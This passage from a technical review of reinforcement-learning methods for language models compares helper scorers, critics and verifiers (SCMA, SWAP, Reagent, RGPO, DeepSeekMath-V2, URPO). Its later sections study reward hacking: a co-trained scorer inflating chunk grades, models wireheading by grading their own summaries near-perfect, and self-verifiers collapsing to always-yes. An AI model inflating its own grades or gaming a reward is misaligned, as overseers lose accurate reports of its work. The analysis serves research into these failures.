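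The results for length are clearer. GSM8K answers were shortest with co-trained helpers and grew steadily longer as the frozen helpers got weaker, so co-training does seem to compress answers more. The reason is less clear because the comparison changes two things at once. Co-trained helpers adapt to the policy, and training them also updates the policy's own weights. Training a helper with separate weights alongside the policy would distinguish the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

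The first row of the ablation is more puzzling. It gives SCMA 73.38% and 5,432 tokens on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the main comparison gives 76.09% and 3,944. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their experiments with α fit the ablation better, since GSM8K answers in those runs ranged from 434 to 630 tokens, which covers the ablation's 588 but not the main comparison's 351. The main result may come from a longer or otherwise different run.

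On the ablation's figures, SCMA would be a point less accurate than plain GRPO with responses 8% shorter, instead of more accurate with responses 33% shorter. RL+LP would match SCMA's accuracy with about 1,000 fewer tokens. No independent group appears to have replicated SCMA, so the better figures come only from one team's runs.

### Measuring a chunk's importance

SCMA is one of many attempts to work out which parts of a long output deserve credit. The 2026 survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models. Much of the other work uses no scorer and instead calculates what each chunk contributes.

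Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with the policy's own probabilities. (They are a different team from the one behind RFPO.) Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens, ending each at a line break. After each chunk, it measures how probable the policy finds the correct answer. Writing ℓ_k for the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after k chunks, the score of chunk k is:

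$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

A chunk scores only if it raises the probability of the correct answer above its previous high. Working out that nine eggs remain should make the correct answer, "18", much more probable, while counting them again adds little. A chunk that only restores probability lost earlier scores nothing.

SWAP penalises length only when an answer exceeds the median length of the correct answers in its group. If the median is 400 tokens, a 600-token answer is 50% over and gets a total penalty of 0.5. SWAP divides this penalty among the answer's chunks in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is the chunk's gain in log-probability and τ is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, three chunks with gains of 2, 0 and 0 get penalties of 0.03, 0.23 and 0.23. Unlike SCMA, SWAP passes these differences on to the tokens. Each token's advantage combines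 the usual score for the whole answer with the sum of the normalised scores for its own chunk and all later ones, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

SWAP was tested on the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as SCMA. Over six tests with 16 samples per problem, it cut average answer length by 56% and raised accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. It shortened MATH-500 answers by two thirds, compared with 7% under SCMA. The comparison is not really fair, because SWAP trained on 40,000 competition-style problems, while SCMA trained on 7,473 easy ones. But SWAP does show that this model can give much shorter answers without being trained with a segmenter or a scorer.

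SWAP's ablations are also relevant to SCMA's central idea, that the length penalty should fall on unimportant text. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the chunks gave 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens. Concentrating it on low-value chunks gave nearly the same accuracy, 46.5%, with about a fifth fewer tokens (4,367). Most of the accuracy gain came from rewarding useful chunks, since the model reached 45.7% with that reward and no length penalty.

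Li and colleagues then tested whether their scores reflect how much a chunk matters to the answer. They took 570 correct answers, deleted one late chunk from each and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random one by 5.5 and a low-scoring one by 1.3. Chen and colleagues report no comparable test of their scorer, so nobody knows whether a chunk rated 5 matters more to the answer than one rated 2.

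Another way to value a segment is to have the policy finish the problem many times from just before and just after it, then compare the success rates. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates advantages from sampled continuations like these, arranged in a tree to save computation. The computation required is a serious obstacle for long reasoning. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used 100 GPU-hours on such estimates for just 30 competition problems. Its own method instead measures the probability the policy gives to a reference answer and a reference solution after each segment, and divides the reward according to how much each segment raises those probabilities. It beat GRPO by 2 to 6 points on four of five tests and lost by 2 on the fifth. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, and the method needs a worked solution, which SCMA does not.

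Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, found a signal in the reasoning that takes fewer resources to obtain. Models often state an answer, continue reasoning and then switch to a different one. Suppose the correct answer is 18 dollars, and the policy reaches it but then continues and finishes with 20. GRPO lowers the probability of the whole text. Their method, DASH, cuts the text wherever the policy states an answer and compares each stated answer with the known one. It slightly raises the probability of the stretch that led to 18 and lowers the probability of the stretch that led to 20, more strongly towards the end of that stretch.

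Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points on three models. Adding it to a variant of GRPO on the first model raised the average by 1.3 points but lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.8 points. The answers were no shorter than with that variant alone, although the model abandoned approaches 41% less often. DASH also needs stated answers to check, which limits it to subjects such as mathematics and code.

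### Where to cut

SCMA uses a separate model call for segmentation, which is probably unnecessary, but the choice of cut points does matter. When Li and colleagues varied them in SWAP, sentence-sized chunks gave 79.3% on MATH-500, cuts at every line break gave 84.4%, cuts at words such as "wait" gave 85.7%, and their 350-token chunks gave 86.5%. The smallest pieces did worst, perhaps because a single sentence rarely changes the odds of a correct answer by a measurable amount. SCMA instructs its segmenter to find the smallest meaningful pieces, though a scorer that reads for meaning may handle them better than a probability calculation does.

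Other methods use simple rules. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) cuts at full stops and line breaks outside formulas, then merges short pieces. The resulting segments are about 120 tokens long, and a jointly trained model estimates their value. *SCA* (2026) makes a single cut between the thinking and the final answer, and pushes the model to shorten only the thinking. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the policy marks the boundaries of its own thoughts as it writes, so it needs no separate segmenter.

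### A frozen judge that labels steps

Among methods that keep a helper, *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to SCMA. A language model with fixed weights divides each correct answer into steps and labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, multiplied by discounts for the other four kinds and by a mild discount for the number of steps. Wrong answers receive a reward of 0, as in SCMA. Unlike SCMA, *SCOPE-RL* counts steps rather than tokens, so it penalizes a long redundant step no more than a short one.

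This is the second of two training stages. The first breaks hard problems into sub-questions and gives partial credit for answering them in order. On Qwen3-8B, most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage, which reached 65.86%, against 55.80% for plain GRPO. Training with the judge then shortened answers from 6,948 tokens to 5,815 while accuracy rose only slightly, to 66.35%, so the helper's main effect, as with SCMA, was to make answers shorter.

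Liu and colleagues also tried simpler substitutes from the same starting point:

| Second stage | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels each step | 66.35% | 5,815 |
| Same judge gives one score per answer | 63.98% | 7,277 |
| Penalty for overlong answers | 59.81% | 6,424 |
| No training, only a prompt asking for concise reasoning | 62.53% | 4,115 |

These results are probably the best evidence that dividing the text is worthwhile when a helper does the scoring. The first two rows used the same judge, and labelling steps beat a single overall score on both measures. The penalty for overlong answers lowered accuracy by six points, and answers were still longer than with the judge. Anyone who mainly wants short answers might reasonably consider the method in the last row first, since it needs no training and lowers accuracy by less than four points.

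Three experts also compared 200 pairs of correct answers and preferred SCOPE-RL's to plain GRPO's 70.5% of the time. Such human checks are rare in this literature, but this one covers both stages together, so it can't isolate the judge's effect.

### Better-aimed penalties without a helper

Some recent methods keep the length penalty but restrict where it applies. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) groups segments by length and penalises each group separately, in response to the same training collapses that Chen and colleagues saw. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalises only tokens that the policy generated with high entropy, and only in the part of a correct answer that exceeds the length of a shorter correct one.

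*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) shortens reasoning without segmenting it. Its method penalises a long answer only if the model already solves the problem and has produced a shorter answer to it. Responses became 20% to 40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy, and a model trained on mathematics also wrote shorter answers to coding and general-knowledge questions. SCMA's reported reductions are about as large, but it requires two extra model calls for every answer sampled in training.

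## Critiques: how written feedback changes the policy

SCMA's scorer produces numbers that can go straight into the reward, whereas a critic produces sentences. Another GSM8K problem asks how many hours each of four painters works if they paint a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks. One model correctly found 189 hours, then divided by four and answered 47.25. A useful critique would point out that 189 is already the figure for each painter. That comment contains more information than a reward of 0, but a policy update needs either a number or a text to make more likely.

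Critiques can reach the weights in three main ways:

- The critic ends its comments with a score, which becomes part of the reward.
- The policy reads the critique during training and tries again, and the second attempt earns a reward like any other.
- The policy tries again after reading the critique, and training then makes the improved answer more likely as a response to the original question alone.

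Some methods combine critiques with scores. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists work that trains reward models to turn critiques into scores for single tokens or short spans.

### A critique that ends in a score

In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for agents, models that answer a question in several steps using tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. The critic, Agent-RRM, reads an agent's whole attempt without seeing the correct answer. It writes an analysis of the reasoning and tool use, then a short critique for the agent to read, and finally a score from 0 to 1.

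The critic and the agent both started from Qwen3-8B. The critic first learned to imitate 28,000 judgements that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written about attempts by various other models. Training with GRPO on another 90,000 examples then refined its analyses and scores.

Fan and colleagues used the critic in three versions of an agent called Reagent.

Reagent-C does not change the agent's weights. The agent answers, the critic comments, and the agent tries again with the comments in its prompt. In one test, the agent had to find the explosive force of the 1908 Tunguska event in the Encyclopedia Britannica and name a US nuclear test of the same size. It guessed 5 megatons from search results. The critic pointed out that it had never opened the Britannica page. On its second attempt, the agent opened the page, found 15 megatons and gave the right answer. This version needs the critic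 at run time, so the critic is not a training-only helper.

Reagent-R uses only the score, in the reward

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{critic}}$$

A correct answer gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so the critic can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the update depends only on the critic's scores.

Reagent-U uses both the score and the critique. The agent makes a set of first attempts, then revises each one after reading its critique. GRPO compares the first attempts and the revisions in a single group. Neither Reagent-R nor Reagent-U needs the critic after training.

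| Version | Critic at run time | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | No | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 46.7% |
| Reagent-C | Yes | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| Trained without the critic | No | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Reagent-R | No | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| Reagent-U | No | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% | 60.0% |

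On the first three tests, which require searching for information, most of the improvement over the original model came from imitating 55,600 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and then training on the rule's reward, without the critic. Adding the score gained 9 points on xbench but only 2.9 on GAIA, or three of its 103 text questions. Fan and colleagues' figures show a slight fall on GSM8K, from 94.5% to 94.1%, although they report that the score helped on every benchmark. Performance levelled off at weights between 0.2 and 0.4, a range that includes the 0.3 they used, and dipped at 0.5.

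Reagent-U did better than Reagent-R on nearly every test, including GAIA, where it answered seven more questions correctly. This suggests that the text of the critique helped beyond the score alone. However, Reagent-U also trains on two attempts where Reagent-R trains on one, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the critique from that of the extra attempt.

### Practising with the critique in the prompt

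Suppose Reagent-U's agent makes two first attempts, both wrong, and both revisions are right. If we ignore the critic's scores, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training makes the first attempts less likely and the revisions more likely, but it reinforces each revision given a prompt that contains the failed attempt and the critique. The deployed agent will never see such a prompt, so any benefit from the revisions has to carry over through the shared weights.

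*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote critiques for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which made a second attempt after reading them. The scores below are for first attempts without a critique, since that is how people would use the model.

| Training method | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | Binary Matrix | MATH500 |
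|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 38.5% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, second attempt after a critique | 35.2% | 38.4% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
| Revised answers trained on the original prompt | 80.2% | 83.0% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 90.5% | 97.8% | 56.7% |

The first three columns are reasoning puzzles. On two of them, and on MATH500, putting critiques in the prompt gave no improvement over ordinary GRPO. The policy got better at using critiques, but not at solving problems without them. Binary Matrix is a large exception, so practice with critiques can carry over, but not reliably.

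The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that keeping the critique in the prompt preserves everything the critic wrote but may also teach a model to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

### How a hint teaches dependence

The duck problem shows why help in the prompt can be harmful. Suppose the prompt includes a worked solution that ends in "9 × 2 = 18", and the policy samples four answers. In two it copies the 18, and in the other two it works the problem out but makes a mistake in one.

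| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 18 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Copies 18 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Works it out correctly | 1 | +0.58 |
| Works it out and slips | 0 | −1.73 |

Copying has an average advantage of +0.58 and working the problem out has −0.58, so training favours copying. Copying is the right approach when the prompt contains the answer, but at deployment there is no answer to copy, and the policy has had less reinforcement for doing the arithmetic.

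The remedy is to generate the answer with help but update the policy as if it had answered the original question. This makes the worked answer more likely given only the facts about the ducks, and each of its steps follows from those facts or from an earlier step. This doesn't solve the problem entirely, because a bare "18" would also become more likely, and the policy can only memorise it, so it matters how much the hint gives away.

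### Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, a method built around this remedy. RGPO adds to the prompt a rationale, a reference solution supplied with the training problem, along with rule-based scores for an earlier attempt. It has no critic model, but a critic's comments could go in the same place.

In RGPO, the policy first makes four attempts at each problem without help, and GRPO updates the policy on those attempts. If the policy has been failing the problem, it makes four more attempts with part of the rationale in the prompt. RGPO keeps a guided answer only if it gets a higher reward than every unguided attempt. It then trains the policy to produce that answer from the original prompt, without the rationale.

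The first pass through the data gives no hints. If all four unguided attempts at a problem fail, the next pass reveals one more segment of its solution, and if any succeeds, the next pass reveals one fewer. A calculation by Phan and colleagues implies that, with four attempts, hints tend to shrink once the policy succeeds about 16% of the time.

With right-or-wrong rewards, RGPO can keep a guided answer only when every unguided one has failed, which is when GRPO gives the policy no learning signal. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 20% of the time with a hint. Eight unguided attempts have an 8% chance of including a correct answer, while four unguided and four guided attempts have a 61% chance. For a fixed number of attempts, replacing unguided attempts with guided ones raises this chance whenever guided attempts succeed more often.

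Phan and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where each hard problem required four difficult choices, with 16 options per choice. The policy began by guessing at random, so its initial chance of getting all four right was at most 1 in 65,536. The rationales were wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult choice, and a full rationale also revealed the final answer. The table shows accuracy on new hard problems without hints.

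| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| GRPO with additional updates on hinted prompts | 0.4% |
| GRPO with the full rationale always in the prompt | 1.0% |
| RGPO, always showing the full rationale | 1.0% |
| RGPO, keeping wrong guided answers too | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

Guessing would score 1%, since there are 100 possible final answers. The version of RGPO that always showed the full rationale reached 71.2% on the hard problems it had trained on, so it had memorised answers despite training on the original prompt. Both the limit on hints and the check on rewards were therefore necessary here. However, the simulation suits RGPO because the same choices recur across problems. About seven accepted answers per run were enough to start learning.

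The gains on real models were smaller. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.1% on four sets of mathematics problems before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. HINT, the best of the other methods that used outside guidance, reached 21.8%. On three tests outside mathematics, RGPO averaged 32.2% and GRPO averaged 28.3%.

A separate experiment on visual mathematics problems measured dependence directly, by comparing RGPO with training that always supplied the full solution.

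| Hint at test time | Always trained with the full solution | RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| None | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Shuffled solution | 20.4% | 25.5% |

Someone who tested only with hints would have picked the wrong model. A shuffled solution lowered both models' scores by about 13 points compared with no hint, so Phan and colleagues' claim that RGPO also better resists misleading hints is doubtful.

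RGPO can also work with written feedback alone. In a game where the player must make 24 from four numbers, a program generated written feedback on the policy's errors, for example that its expression came to 12 and needed to be larger. Accuracy was 36.67%, compared with 40.00% with solution traces and 33.33% for a competing model trained on rewritten expert solutions. Every score in the comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the test probably had 30 problems, and each gap would be one problem.

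### Training on revisions that follow a critique

Song and colleagues applied the same remedy with a critic model. Their update, which produced the third row of their results above, is:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \left(R(y') - \bar{R}_{\text{first}}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

Here y′ is the revised answer, x is the original question without the critique, and the baseline is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of +0.75. If the baseline were the revisions' own average, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from a very good critique. As the policy learns to succeed without help, the first attempts' average reward rises and the updates shrink.

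Strictly, the update should also correct for the revision coming from a different prompt. To do this, each update is multiplied by the probability of y′ without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.007. Song and colleagues found that omitting the correction worked better than including or capping it, although omitting it introduces some bias.

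The researchers also replaced each critique with a single sentence saying whether the answer was correct. The policy then learned less from its revisions, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. However, the critic was about 30 times larger than the policy. Its critiques may have passed on some of its own problem-solving ability, so a critic no stronger than the policy might help less.

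### Learning to write the critique

The critique can itself be the training target. In the last row of Song and colleagues' results, the policy was trained to predict what the critic would write about its answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. On the puzzles and MATH500, this did better than training on revisions, but it did worse on two tests of creative writing. Their explanation is that a critique lets the model learn from every token, even when all its answers fail and receive the same reward.

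*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without critiques to imitate. Wang, Li and colleagues took a model that answers questions about images and trained it only to choose the better of two answers, using 40,000 examples. Its average score across a wide range of benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4. Most of those benchmarks test answering questions rather than judging answers, so learning to judge answers can evidently improve a model's own answers.

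### Real flaws and invented ones

So far, a critique has counted as good if it led to better answers, but a critique can do that without being accurate. When Agent-RRM critiqued the 47.25-hour answer to the painters problem, it missed the agent's mistaken division by four and instead criticized the first piece of Python code for not printing its result. The agent still got the correct answer, 189, on its second attempt. Training that rewarded a critic whenever the revision succeeded would have rewarded this critique.

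Accepting revisions by their reward has a similar weakness, since a revision can earn full marks despite bad reasoning. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the policy had to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. Its first attempt gave the right answer, 36, but did not put it in a box. The revision added the box but kept an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers. It received full marks, so that argument became part of the training target.

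People can also mistake a false critique for a true one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that helped human trainers compare ChatGPT's answers. To train it, people inserted bugs into code and then judged critiques of that code. Trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. But it still invented bugs, and trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about them. When it was made to search harder for problems, it also invented more. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

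One precaution is to give the critic reliable information. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) shows its critic the official score for an attempt and instructs it to base its suggestions strictly on that score. This should stop the critic from praising a failure, but it can still misidentify the cause, because the score doesn't show why the attempt failed.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second model to check the critic. Their critic, called a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on the format of its output and on how close its score was to a human expert's. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case, a verifier would earn full reward for also giving 0.5,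 even if it based that score on an algebra mistake that wasn't there.

The second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses, then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the reward terms are multiplied, the invented algebra mistake now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects it. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so they are not ground truth.

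The meta-verifier also checks only for false alarms. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises a missed error. In the last two rounds of training, an automated process replaced the experts. It ran the verifier many times on each proof, had the meta-verifier check the reported flaws, and labelled the proof correct if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. A flawed proof would therefore be labelled correct if the verifier missed its errors every time. Shao and colleagues say that, when checked, the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement.

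The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proofs, this model tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write an assessment after each proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the assessment's. A wrong proof earns 0 if the model calls it correct and 0.24 if the model accurately identifies the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

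The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts marking the proofs. The separate verifier had been removed, so the deployed model checked its own work. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 assessments of each, and used them to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

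## Helpers that share the policy's reward or weights

SCMA's scorer runs on the policy's own weights and, apart from a small reward for correct formatting, receives the same reward as the policy. Its scores aren't checked against an outside standard, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier was rewarded for agreeing with human experts.

Sharing a reward and sharing weights are separate choices. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses one network to write both the reasoning and the rubrics for grading it, but gives each role its own reward. SCMA shares both the weights and the reward across roles.

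### The case for sharing

Chen and colleagues argue that the roles should share a reward because they depend on each other. The policy can learn which text to drop only if the chunks and scores are sensible, so a helper that performs badly holds back all three roles. They borrow the arrangement from systems that play the strategy game StarCraft II as a team, where all the players share one reward and one network. A shared network also learns from every role's data.

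One reason to share weights is that a second model takes up memory and needs its own training. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a separate reward model can also limit quality, because it usually stays frozen while the policy improves. They call this "competence mismatch" and address it by using one network as both policy and reward model.

URPO trains the referee on sets of answers ranked by an outside source. The network scores each answer, and its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C and the scores rank them A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is 1/3. On open-ended requests, the network writes several answers and scores them all at once, and GRPO uses those scores as the answers' rewards. The network gains nothing by scoring generously, because adding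 two points to every score leaves the advantages unchanged and the referee's own reward comes only from the ranked sets.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 42.24 for training with a separate reward model. It also scored higher as a judge, with 85.15 on the RewardBench test against 83.55 for the separate reward model. The gaps are modest, but they show that a shared network can work. Lu and colleagues stress the importance of the outside rankings, and warn that without them a model might exploit weaknesses in its own rewards. *SPARK* (2025) also uses one network for both roles, and reuses answers from rule-checked training to train it to judge. SCMA has a rule for final answers but no comparable rule for chunk scores.

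### How a shared reward favours inflated grades

SCMA's segmenter and scorer produce part of their own reward, unlike a StarCraft player, whose reward comes from the game. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the consequences of this, but the argument below relies only on their formula.

For a correct answer, each extra point on the score of chunk i changes the reward by

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\alpha\,|s_i|}{L_{\max}}$$

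where |s_i| is the chunk's length and L_max the length of the longest correct answer in the group. This is always positive, and no term in the reward falls when a score is too high. The scorer therefore earns the most by giving every chunk a 5, whatever the text. The format reward doesn't prevent this, because it only requires a score for each chunk.

The earlier example had two correct answers to one problem. One had 600 tokens, including a 300-token stretch of filler that scored 2, and the other had 400. The table shows what happens when the helpers treat the same two answers differently, in a group with no others.

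| What the helpers do | Reward, 600 tokens | Reward, 400 tokens | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks and scores | 0.933 | 1.05 | −1, +1 |
| All fives for the 600-token answer only | 1.1 | 1.05 | +1, −1 |
| All fives for both answers | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0, 0 |
| Filler merged into the essential chunk of the 600-token answer | 1.083 | 1.05 | +1, −1 |

The scorer samples its scores like any other text, so they will sometimes be generous by chance. If only the 600-token answer gets generous scores, GRPO makes that answer and those scores more likely, and makes the stricter scores on the shorter answer less likely. Over many groups, this pushes scores up until they are all fives. The scores then no longer distinguish one correct answer from another, so the pressure to shorten disappears and training continues as plain GRPO on correctness.

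The segmenter can get a similar result by moving boundaries. The filler is next to a 200-token chunk that scored 5. If the segmenter merges the two and the scorer gives the combined 500 tokens a 5, the weighted length falls from 1,000 to 100 and the reward rises from 0.933 to 1.083, although the policy has not removed a word. That 5 is arguably consistent with the scorer's instructions, which reserve the score for text with a key or central role in the reasoning, because the combined chunk contains the key step. In this example, merging raises the reward if the combined chunk scores 4 or 5 and slightly lowers it if the chunk scores 3.

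Several things limit inflation. The scorer is reasonably good at judging what matters in a solution from the start, a weak KL penalty discourages large changes to it, and correctness dominates in groups that mix right and wrong answers. But the Qwen models already answered about 95% of GSM8K correctly before training, so most of their groups probably contained only correct answers, where the chunk scores have their full effect.

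The damage is also limited. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its scores, so inflated grades can only remove the length penalty.

### Two readings of SCMA's training curves

Chen and colleagues' plots show that in the first 30 steps of training, the length penalty was mostly above 0.20 and answers shrank from about 1,150 tokens to 600. Between steps 30 and 80, the penalty dropped towards zero and length settled at 450 to 500 tokens. Over the first 100 steps, the average score rose while the number of chunks fell, and from about step 20 the chunks became much more uneven in length.

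They think the policy learned to leave out the hesitant, repetitive fragments that were common in early answers and had low scores. In their view, the remaining text was essential, so the scorer was right to stop penalising it. They take the uneven chunks as a sign that the segmenter had learned to keep whole calculations together and split off short transitions.

Some of the evidence suggests that the helpers contributed to the shortening. About four fifths of it happened while the penalty was still high, as expected if the scorer was identifying filler. Co-trained helpers also led to shorter GSM8K answers than frozen helpers. If the scorer had given everything a five from the start, SCMA would have been equivalent to plain GRPO, which shortened GSM8K answers much less.

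However, grade inflation would produce the same curves: scores rise, chunks merge, the penalty disappears and answers stop getting shorter. It would also explain why SCMA avoided the collapse seen under the flat RL+LP penalty, where the policy stopped reasoning late in training. Chen and colleagues credit the scorer with protecting the core of the argument, but a penalty that has fallen to zero wouldn't push the policy to stop reasoning either.

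Both explanations may be partly right. The policy may have really compressed its answers at first, and the scorer may have inflated its scores later. The later part of the run is more doubtful. The penalty formula divides by the length of the longest correct answer in the group, so halving every answer would leave the penalty unchanged. A penalty near zero therefore means that the scorer was giving fives to almost all of the text.

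It seems unlikely that almost everything in a 450-token answer to a grade-school problem is essential. Flat penalties brought the two Qwen models down to between 378 and 447 tokens on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues print an SCMA-trained model's answer to the duck problem, which opens with "Okay, let's see" and repeats the whole calculation after reaching 18 dollars. They don't give the chunk scores for this answer, but the repetition doesn't seem to deserve a 5.

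Two checks would help separate the explanations, and both need only saved weights, not new training. In the first, an independent segmenter and scorer with frozen weights, such as copies of the network from before training, would rate answers from step 10 and step 80. The frozen scorer's ratings should rise about as much as the co-trained scorer's did if the filler has gone, and less if the grades are inflated. In the second, equally useful check, the step-80 scorer would rate answers from step 10. Fives for fragments like "Wait, but is there something else" would be strong evidence of inflation. Chen and colleagues report neither check.

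### When a model's own grade is its reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that performed a task and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. Training updated the model on both the answer and the grade, so it could learn to grade differently.

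One task was to summarise a news article in a sentence, with accuracy measured by word overlap with a reference summary. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. A model trained on word overlap instead reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence rather than a response to the incentive. Inflation was far smaller, about 0.20, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right.

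Africa and Ting give a short proof that inflating grades is the best strategy in this set-up. A top grade always earns 1, and an honest grade for imperfect work earns less, so no honest strategy can do as well. SCMA's policy is better protected, because most of its reward depends on a rule. But there is no clear right answer to how important a sentence is in a chain of reasoning, so SCMA's scoring task is more like judging summaries than checking sums.

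### Always-yes collapse

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that acts as its own verifier. The work comes from Cohere and uses its 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, which must follow instructions with several requirements. Another model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If the request is for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions cover the number of bullet points, the subject and the forbidden word. The verifier answers each question, and in the simplest version the reward is the share of yeses, so a response judged to meet two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

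The gold measure was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. When the policy served as its own verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier comes to output "yes" for almost every answer. Bad answers then earn high rewards, and the policy has little left to learn from.

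One cause they identify is that the verifier shares the policy's blind spots, so it tends to overrate the answers that the policy finds easiest to write. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other self-rewarding methods, where models gave too much reward to mistakes they were confident about and the errors compounded. Combining the judgements of several different models reduced the problem.

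The other cause is the shared weights themselves. The policy-gradient formula assumes that changing the weights leaves each answer's reward alone. That fails if the same weights produce the reward. The average reward is then the sum of π_θ(y | x) R_θ(x, y) over all answers y, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \sum_y R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)$$

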